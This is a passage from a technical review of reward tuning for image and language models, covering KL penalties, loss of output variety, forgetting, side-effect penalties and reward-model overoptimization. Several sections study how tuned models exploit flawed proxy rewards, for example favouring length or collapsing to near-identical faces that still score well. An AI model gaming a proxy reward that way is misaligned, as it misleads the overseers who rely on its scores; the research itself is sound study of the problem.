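| Training goal | Proxy: untuned | Proxy: Flow-GRPO | Proxy: GRPO-Guard | Quality: Flow-GRPO | Quality: GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
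| Correct objects and layout | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

When the goal was legible text, GRPO-Guard avoided nearly all the loss of quality, with almost the same gain in accuracy. For objects and layout, it avoided only about a third. In comparisons of 100 pairs of pictures for each goal, people also preferred GRPO-Guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct errors in the reward model.

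In the PickScore results, Flow-GRPO's quality score rose 16% above the untuned model's, even though its faces became nearly identical across seeds and its bodies were distorted. The three reward models rate one image at a time, so a hundred good portraits of the same face would still score well. GRPO-Guard's example images have more varied faces, but the researchers report no diversity score.

GRPO-Guard's ratios still come from single random steps, so they remain noisy, a problem that Ping and colleagues address with Flow-DPPO.

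### Penalizing some directions more than others

Another approach is to restrict changes that make images unrealistic while leaving the model freer to change in other ways. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Turning a brown dog black keeps an image within that part, while adding coloured static takes it outside. Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for image models, does not distinguish between these kinds of change, because it measures errors in the predicted noise the same way in every direction.

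APO, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measures an error $\delta$ by

$$R(\delta)=\|\delta\|^2+\lambda\,\|J^{\top}\delta\|^2.$$

Here $J$ describes how the reference model's prediction responds to small changes in its input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives Diffusion-DPO. The extra term is large in directions where the reference model's prediction changes quickly. These directions usually lead away from realistic images.

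The first test used points that lay on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, with a preference for the right half. DPO moved the points to the right, but many left the circle. APO moved them to the right along the circle. Points can therefore move far without leaving the region the original model learned.

With SD1.5, APO raised PickScore from 21.0 to 22.0 on one set of prompts, compared with 21.6 for Diffusion-DPO. It needed 900 training steps instead of about 2,000 and worked best with a weaker overall penalty. Image variety, measured by LPIPS and DINO, stayed higher than under Diffusion-DPO throughout training, and the gap widened. APO's reward was also higher, so its greater variety didn't come from optimizing less.

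Wang and colleagues calculated FID against COCO, a standard collection of photographs, not against the untuned model's images, so a lower value means that the tuned model's images became more like those photographs. APO's FID fell from about 20 to 16.7 during training, while Diffusion-DPO's rose. The APO model had to move away from its starting point to become more like the photographs, but this FID doesn't measure how far it moved.

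## How much variety do language models lose, and why?

Reward tuning can reduce the variety among an image model's outputs for the same prompt by nearly half. Chatbots also give less varied outputs than the pretrained models they come from, but they go through several stages of training, any of which could cause the loss.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the stages using Olmo 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each one. They compared 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values, and drew 16 outputs per prompt from each copy at the same temperature. They measured variety in wording with adjusted n-gram counts, and variety in meaning, or semantic diversity, with sentence-embedding distance. They also calculated entailment scores and the Vendi score, the effective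 number of different outputs. When a model reasoned in writing before answering, they measured only the final answer.

### Which stage removes the variety?

The copies form three lines that start from the same pretrained model. The Think line went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same three stages, but its supervised examples came from more sources and did not include the written reasoning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

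| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, the two reward stages had no net effect on variety. In the Instruct line, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 38 of the 66 points lost. Anyone who compared only the finished chatbots with the pretrained model would therefore blame reward optimization for much narrowing that happened before it, although some of the supervised examples came from reward-tuned models.

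In the Instruct line, preference tuning with DPO still removed 23 of the 62 points that remained, or more than a third. On XSum, a test of one-sentence news summaries, it cut the average distance between outputs from 0.28 to 0.08. In the Think line, DPO removed only about a tenth of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had already narrowed so much that DPO had little left to remove.

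The Instruct line's 38% loss is also the net result of more than one round of training. Its developers started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, which had left 38% of the variety, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the training examples, whether the model starts with less variety or more.

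The RL-Zero result is a weaker defence of reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models hardly improved. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they got 50% to 61% of answers right on the first try, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the final Think model. So the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could match the Think model's accuracy and still keep nearly all the variety. The RL-Zero models also trained without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't be what preserved their variety.

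Other studies mostly agree that supervised fine-tuning matters a lot. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers. When told to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning moved models the most towards the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little. The study measured agreement between models rather than variety within one model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety within OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and found significant drops at all three stages.

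### Does supervised fine-tuning create the narrowing?

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that supervised fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences that the model learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they later tested, such as time and nostalgia, or used the images that the model came to favour. The model still favoured a particular image for each of four topics.

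They then added one metaphor per topic to the training set. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs. When the added metaphor used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't start using it, and 48% of its metaphors for time still involved a river.

Repeating the implausible metaphor for time changed this result, and five to seven copies were enough for the model to learn it. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new habit, and millions of examples from only two models could easily repeat a habit that often. The Olmo 3 results fit both explanations, since pretraining may supply the favourites and narrow fine-tuning examples may strengthen them or add new ones.

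### More varied words, fewer ideas

The average semantic distance between two Olmo 3 outputs for the same prompt, across the 15 tasks, fell from 0.32 before tuning to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of different outputs fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to 1.8.

Lexical diversity often rose while semantic diversity fell. In story writing, the Think model's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories used more varied language but had more similar content. The n-gram score pools all the outputs, so part of its rise may come from the tuned model repeating itself less within a story. On XSum, both scores fell.

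An AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a tuned model is probably better for someone who wants one story. But asking a tuned model for 16 stories yields the equivalent of 2.6 different ones, down from 6.9.

The narrowing may matter most on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and disputed topics, the Think line lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Its entailment score stayed slightly above 1, meaning its answers contradicted each other more than they implied each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

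They also tested whether written reasoning causes the narrowing by making the Think models answer immediately. They concluded that this did not restore variety on any task, which is roughly right for most tasks but inconsistent with their own summarization results. Without the reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the pretrained model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%, so mistakes may account for much of the regained variety.

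### Variety that consists of mistakes

A model can lose variety just by making fewer errors, which is an improvement. For example, a model that gives the right answer to a sum 16 times is less varied than one that gives 16 different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs and once over correct outputs only. If tuning only removes errors, diversity falls across all outputs but stays the same among correct ones. If diversity among correct outputs also falls, the model is giving fewer kinds of correct answer.

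The table compares the pretrained model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs only | Share that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
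| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues report how much of the lost variety came from narrowing among acceptable answers rather than from removing faulty ones. The share was highest for IFEval, at 83%, where many different answers can meet the same instructions. It was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval, where nearly all the loss came from removing faulty programs. The MBPP figure doesn't match their detailed results, which give 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model.

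The comparison isn't exact, because a prompt counts towards the second measure only if the model answers it correctly at least twice. The pretrained model's correct answers included in that measure therefore come disproportionately from easier prompts.

Correct answers can also become less varied even when overall diversity doesn't fall. One RL-Zero model, trained on code for longer than the others, solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems on the first try, far more than the pretrained model. Its outputs overall stayed about as varied as before (0.44 against 0.41), but diversity among its correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

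Variety among correct answers helps when people sample several answers and take the most common one. An RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without written reasoning both scored about 49% on MATH-Algebra, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Voting over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in board games. Supervised fine-tuning made a model's moves more accurate but often reduced their variety more than the accuracy gain required. Training on several optimal moves for each position, instead of one, preserved more variety at comparable performance.

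### Why a KL penalty does not protect variety

Developers often use a KL penalty partly to keep outputs varied. But the earlier formula for the optimum of the penalized objective also fixes the odds between any two answers, because the constant $Z$ cancels in their ratio:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{q(a)}{q(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new odds are therefore the reference odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. Suppose a model writes equally often about a fox and a lighthouse when asked for a children's story, and the reward model scores the fox story 0.1 higher.

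| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor | Share of fox stories at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

The penalty does so little at low strengths because a model can abandon alternatives without much KL divergence. Going from 100 equally likely stories to one produces a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046. If one story's reward is 0.05 above the average, a model that always tells it does better on the penalized objective than one that keeps all 100 equally likely.

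A stronger penalty preserves variety but also limits how much the reward rises. He et al. showed both effects in a small diffusion model whose high-reward outputs fell into several separate groups. With a large penalty weight $\beta$ the reward barely rose, and with a small one the model's variety collapsed.

### Is the objective built to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from the odds formula that a model with less variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. More data, more computing power or a better optimizer would not help, because the best possible model under the usual settings concentrates on one kind of answer. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by more than $10^{43}$.

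They also point to a problem when answers earn equal rewards, as correct answers in mathematics do. The optimal model keeps the reference model's odds between those answers whatever the value of $\beta$, so a correct solution that was rare stays rare.

This supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. An optimum that keeps the baseline's relative probabilities for correct answers may fail that standard, but it also keeps the variety that already existed among them. Equal rewards therefore explain why rare solutions stay rare after tuning, but they don't explain why common ones disappear.

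Their own experiment shows that the training process can also reduce variety. They trained a small language model to answer either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but the others settled on 2. The formula can't explain a switch to the less likely answer when the rewards are equal, so those collapses must come from the training process. For example, an answer that happens to come up more often early on may receive more reinforcement and become even more likely.

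Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes KL(tuned‖target), which lets a model concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes approximating KL(target‖tuned) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters mainly when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks by minimizing either divergence, but neither helps if the target has only one peak.

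They also tested a penalty on KL(reference‖tuned). Its optimum can be varied or concentrated, depending on $\beta$ and the rewards, and it also leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged. In the experiment with 1 and 2, neither direction of the KL penalty reliably preserved both answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, but this gives little protection. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the lighthouse story is still possible, but a user would have to ask about 22,000 times to expect to see it once. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, for any fixed KL penalty, the best strategy's probability approaches 1 as the gap between it and the second-best strategy grows.

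*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes, rather than to the penalty itself. This fits the odds formula, since without the penalty the objective would favor only the highest-reward outputs. "Designed to collapse" is therefore best read as a criticism of the whole objective, including its rewards and its typically weak penalty.

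GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks a good answer $z$ that the reference model finds likely, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$R(z) + \beta\,\log\frac{q(z)}{q(y)}.$$

Rare good answers thus get a bonus that exactly offsets their low reference probability. Putting this reward into the odds formula gives odds of 1, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two answers almost equally often.

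The gains were less clear on creative questions. The best version of MARA averaged 4.6 meaningfully different answers per prompt, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untuned model, and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But its semantic diversity was 0.193, the same as GRPO's and below the untuned model's 0.220.

This theory explains only part of Olmo 3's loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty, and that most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward. The odds formula applies best to DPO, whose training objective is derived from the same optimum.

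### Larger models and a possible remedy

If supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a narrow set of examples, a larger model may become less varied because it imitates them more closely. Springer, Advani and colleagues tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They asked the models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the location, genre and main character's name. They measured diversity as the average entropy of these labels.

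Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories, but after instruction tuning, larger models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once helped but didn't close the gap. The released instruction-tuned models had also been through preference tuning, so this comparison alone can't show that supervised fine-tuning caused the reversal.

Springer and colleagues then trained their own models without a reward stage. The more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning examples, the less varied its outputs were, and adding more examples reduced variety further. When they fine-tuned models on stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, the variety of topics in the outputs rose with the variety in the examples. Model size had a less regular effect in these models. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the diversity score by 1.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.8 at 1 billion and 1.7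 at 2.5 billion.

Their remedy separates learning what to write about from learning how to write it. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage, describing details such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to produce varied tags. The fine-tuning examples also contain tags, but errors in predicting them don't count toward the training objective. The model therefore learns how to answer given a set of tags, with little pressure to imitate the examples' narrow choice of subjects. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer that follows them.

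| Story diversity score | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with protected tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

For the largest model, the loss of variety fell from 1.68 to 0.26 points, which the paper describes as a sixfold reduction. The method recovered about 85% of the lost variety at that size, but only 56% at 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every size. The stories were also more varied at the same judged quality.

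The method requires developers to tag the pretraining data, which makes it hard to add to an existing model. Diversity stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when the model had been pretrained without tags, or when it generated answers without them. Springer and colleagues didn't follow their fine-tuning with DPO or reinforcement learning. A later reward stage with a weak KL penalty could favour whichever topics and settings score slightly higher, removing the variety that the tags had protected.

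## Does moving less mean fewer side effects?

A weak KL penalty does little to protect variety, but staying close to the baseline might still limit other side effects. Researchers have tried a similar idea on reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds. These agents can break things that their reward doesn't cover, so the researchers add an impact measure, which penalizes an agent for how much its actions change the world compared with a baseline.

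*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) bases the penalty on which states of the world the agent can still reach. If the agent needs $N$ steps to reach a state, that state's reachability is $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.59, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Breaking a vase therefore brings a large penalty, because the reachability of every state with an intact vase drops to 0.

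*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaces states with goals. It gives the agent a set of extra rewards and calculates how much of each the agent could still earn after an action $a$, written $Q_i(s,a)$. The penalty is based on the difference from a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing:

$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|.$$

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated extra rewards made agents cautious but still effective in small grid worlds. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals often keeps its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified that goal.

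The choice of baseline matters here too. Suppose a cleaning robot works in an office where people also move the furniture. If the baseline is the office as it was in the morning, the robot can reduce its penalty by returning everyone's chairs to where they were. If the baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing from now on, it has no such incentive.

Unlike impact measures, which track lost options, KL divergence measures changes in the probabilities of outputs, so a harmless change of wording can increase it as much as a lost ability. Whether it still tracks side effects depends on two separate empirical questions: whether models that move further forget more of their earlier abilities, and whether they lose more of the true reward on the task they are being trained for.

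### A test of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the claim about forgetting in *RL's Razor*. They trained the chat model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and the robot model OpenVLA 7B on picking up a can in a simulator. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning on correct examples against reinforcement learning that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

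Gentle training usually reduces both learning and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between the two. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by losing earlier abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

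They looked for the cause in a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to label pictures of handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained it on this task together with recognizing items of clothing, then on the digits alone, and measured forgetting by its loss of accuracy on clothing. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

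Forgetting on clothing closely followed KL(reference‖tuned) on the digits, and the results from reinforcement learning and both supervised versions fell on the same curve. That curve had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the equivalent figure was 0.71. Other predictors did less well in the digit experiment:

| Predictor of forgetting | $R^2$ |
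|---|---|
| KL(reference‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖reference) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Squared differences in output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in the weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The two directions of KL divergence predicted forgetting almost equally well. Total variation may have done worse because it can't exceed 1, whereas KL divergence keeps growing as the original answers become rarer. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly because small changes sometimes caused it and large ones sometimes didn't.

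### The oracle experiment

Aggressive training could increase both distance and forgetting, so a close fit between them doesn't prove that one causes the other. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept using supervised fine-tuning and changed only the labels. For each picture, they calculated the distribution over only correct answers that was closest to the original model's. This "oracle" distribution drops the wrong answers and keeps the original odds between the correct ones.

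Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original model assigns probability 0.4 to 4, 0.1 to each of the other even digits, and 0.2 in total to the odd digits. The oracle divides the even probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.5 for 4 and 0.125 for each of the others. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. A model that always outputs 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

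The network trained on oracle labels forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In a related test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network matched that network's results, so the answers a model learned seemed to matter more than the training method. This is good evidence for the minimal-change hypothesis because it compares models of similar accuracy. But it comes from a small network with ten possible answers, and the oracle labels were more varied than the other two sets, which may have helped reduce forgetting.

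### Why reinforcement learning stays close

When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, each update works like discarding the model's wrong outputs and imitating the rest. Discarding wrong outputs gives the closest distribution that is always correct, as in the oracle calculation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeating these two steps converges to

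$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\Pi$ is the set of distributions that the model can represent, and $P^*$ is the set of distributions that are always correct. The model therefore reaches the distribution closest to $\pi_0$ among those in both $\Pi$ and $P^*$, without any KL penalty.

The proof assumes that the set of outputs is finite, that imitation is nearly exact at each step, and that $\Pi$ is an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that neural networks generally don't form. It also assumes that every distribution in $\Pi$ gives every output some probability and that at least one distribution in $\Pi$ is always correct. These last two assumptions contradict each other if any output is wrong, so the theorem at best describes a limit that training approaches.

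The theorem doesn't explain why a small shift on the new task should protect other abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of this. It also has little bearing on preference tuning. When answers can be checked, many outputs tie for the highest reward, so training can settle on the ones nearest the baseline. A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, so maximizing its score without a penalty for moving away from the baseline favours the single highest-scoring output, however far away it is.

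### On-policy data

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between the two training methods in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its accuracy on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions, so the penalty wasn't the main reason GRPO caused so little forgetting.

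Chen and colleagues attribute it to on-policy data, meaning outputs that the model generates as it trains. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the training prompts, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting, and the model became about as accurate as when it was trained to imitate a larger model.

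They illustrate the effect with a distribution that has one peak for old abilities and another near the new task. Supervised fine-tuning makes the new examples more probable and can take that probability from the old peak. Reinforcement learning mostly moves the peak that is already near the new task. In their simulation, learning the new task through supervised fine-tuning reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning hardly reduced it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar model: fine-tuning only on new examples has a single optimum, at which the old peak has disappeared.

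Reinforcement learning doesn't always forget less than supervised fine-tuning. When the simulated model had only one peak, it forgot slightly more (0.70 against 0.64). With two peaks, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

### Does the relationship hold up?

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(reference‖tuned) and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. Their detailed results for two small models on three tasks suggest why. KL divergence distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, but it was a poor guide to which of two supervised versions would forget more. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six cases. One supervised version imitated a larger model and the other imitated the model's own earlier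 answers, and the one that moved further forgot more in only two of the six cases. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on general knowledge, for example, the supervised version with a divergence of 9.2 lost 11.9 points, while the one with a divergence of 3.0 lost 14.0.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relationship in models learning new facts from two collections of documents: 5,000 invented news stories and biomedical texts from BioASQ. The table shows the correlation between KL divergence on the training documents and forgetting on two other tests.

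| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

In three of the four BioASQ comparisons, models that had moved further forgot less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none is. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute that models that move less forget less in this setting. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the contrast in the other studies.

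A KL penalty was also unreliable. After fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without a penalty and to 27.6% with one. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the penalty prevented almost all of the mathematics loss but lowered accuracy on questions about the news from 44.6% to 37.4%.

Padmanabhan and colleagues got better results by using KL divergence to teach the new facts. Their method, DiSC, trains a model to match a frozen copy's predictions for a sentence when only the copy is given the preceding part of the document. Among versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that they selected for limited forgetting, DiSC answered 44.2% of the news questions correctly and ordinary fine-tuning answered 36.3%, with similar mathematics scores.

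The study also found that models mostly lost the abilities that earlier post-training had improved, such as instruction following, mathematics and programming. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state. If so, a model can move away from one baseline by returning to an earlier one, and we can't tell this from its distance from the reference model.

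Other recent results are just as mixed:

- Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less.
- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link between KL divergence and forgetting for evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights, but none for GRPO.
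- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had shifted by almost exactly the same amount, using a measure of the same kind as KID. One retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.
- *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied models that learn to match another model's predictions. The best predictor of forgetting was the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and it made little difference which model's outputs they trained on.

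The learning rate could explain part of the original relationship, because larger updates tend to increase both KL divergence and forgetting. Sabbaghi and colleagues produced their range of divergences partly by varying the learning rate. Some papers already treat the relationship as settled. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it, and *GFT* (2026) uses KL divergence as a proxy for forgetting, although *GFT*'s benchmark results rank the training methods in a similar order to their KL divergence.

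Limiting the shift on prompts that use the old abilities may work better. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that holding a model's predictions steady on earlier training data prevented forgetting better than training on that data again. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) nearly eliminated forgetting by combining a KL penalty with data resembling the earlier training material, though this slightly impaired learning. But developers need to know which abilities they want to protect, and measuring KL divergence on the new task is attractive because it doesn't require this.

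### Distance and true reward

The rewards in *RL's Razor* checked for success directly, which left the models little to exploit. In their experiments on overoptimization, Gao and colleagues examined what happens when the reward itself is flawed. They wrote $d$ for the square root of KL(tuned‖reference) and found that the true reward, measured from its starting level, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

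The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly they erode. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at 6.25 nats and the gain would be gone at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to about 10.

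Moving a little from the baseline usually improves true reward, so true reward behaves differently from forgetting. How far a model can usefully move depends on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons to train them on reduced overoptimization, while the size of the tuned model hardly affected how far it had moved when true reward peaked.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise were normally distributed with the same spread, the true reward would rise half as much as the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

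Under this explanation, a KL penalty should help, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, models trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than models trained without one, but the same true reward. So at the same proxy reward, the penalized model had moved less. Before true reward peaked, moving less meant a lower true reward, the opposite of what the minimal-change hypothesis predicts. The smaller shift would have been an advantage only past the peak. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

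Best-of-n sampling moves outputs much less from the baseline than reinforcement learning does to reach the same proxy reward, but the relationship between proxy and true reward was similar for both methods. As proxy reward rose, reinforcement learning at first had somewhat lower true reward than best-of-n sampling, then reached a higher peak.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

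With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fit the results well. Models with weak penalties often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length was a better predictor of the change in its probability when the model had a smaller KL budget, which limits movement more tightly. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length. Much of a small shift can therefore be a side effect, such as greater sensitivity to length.

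### How far is too far?

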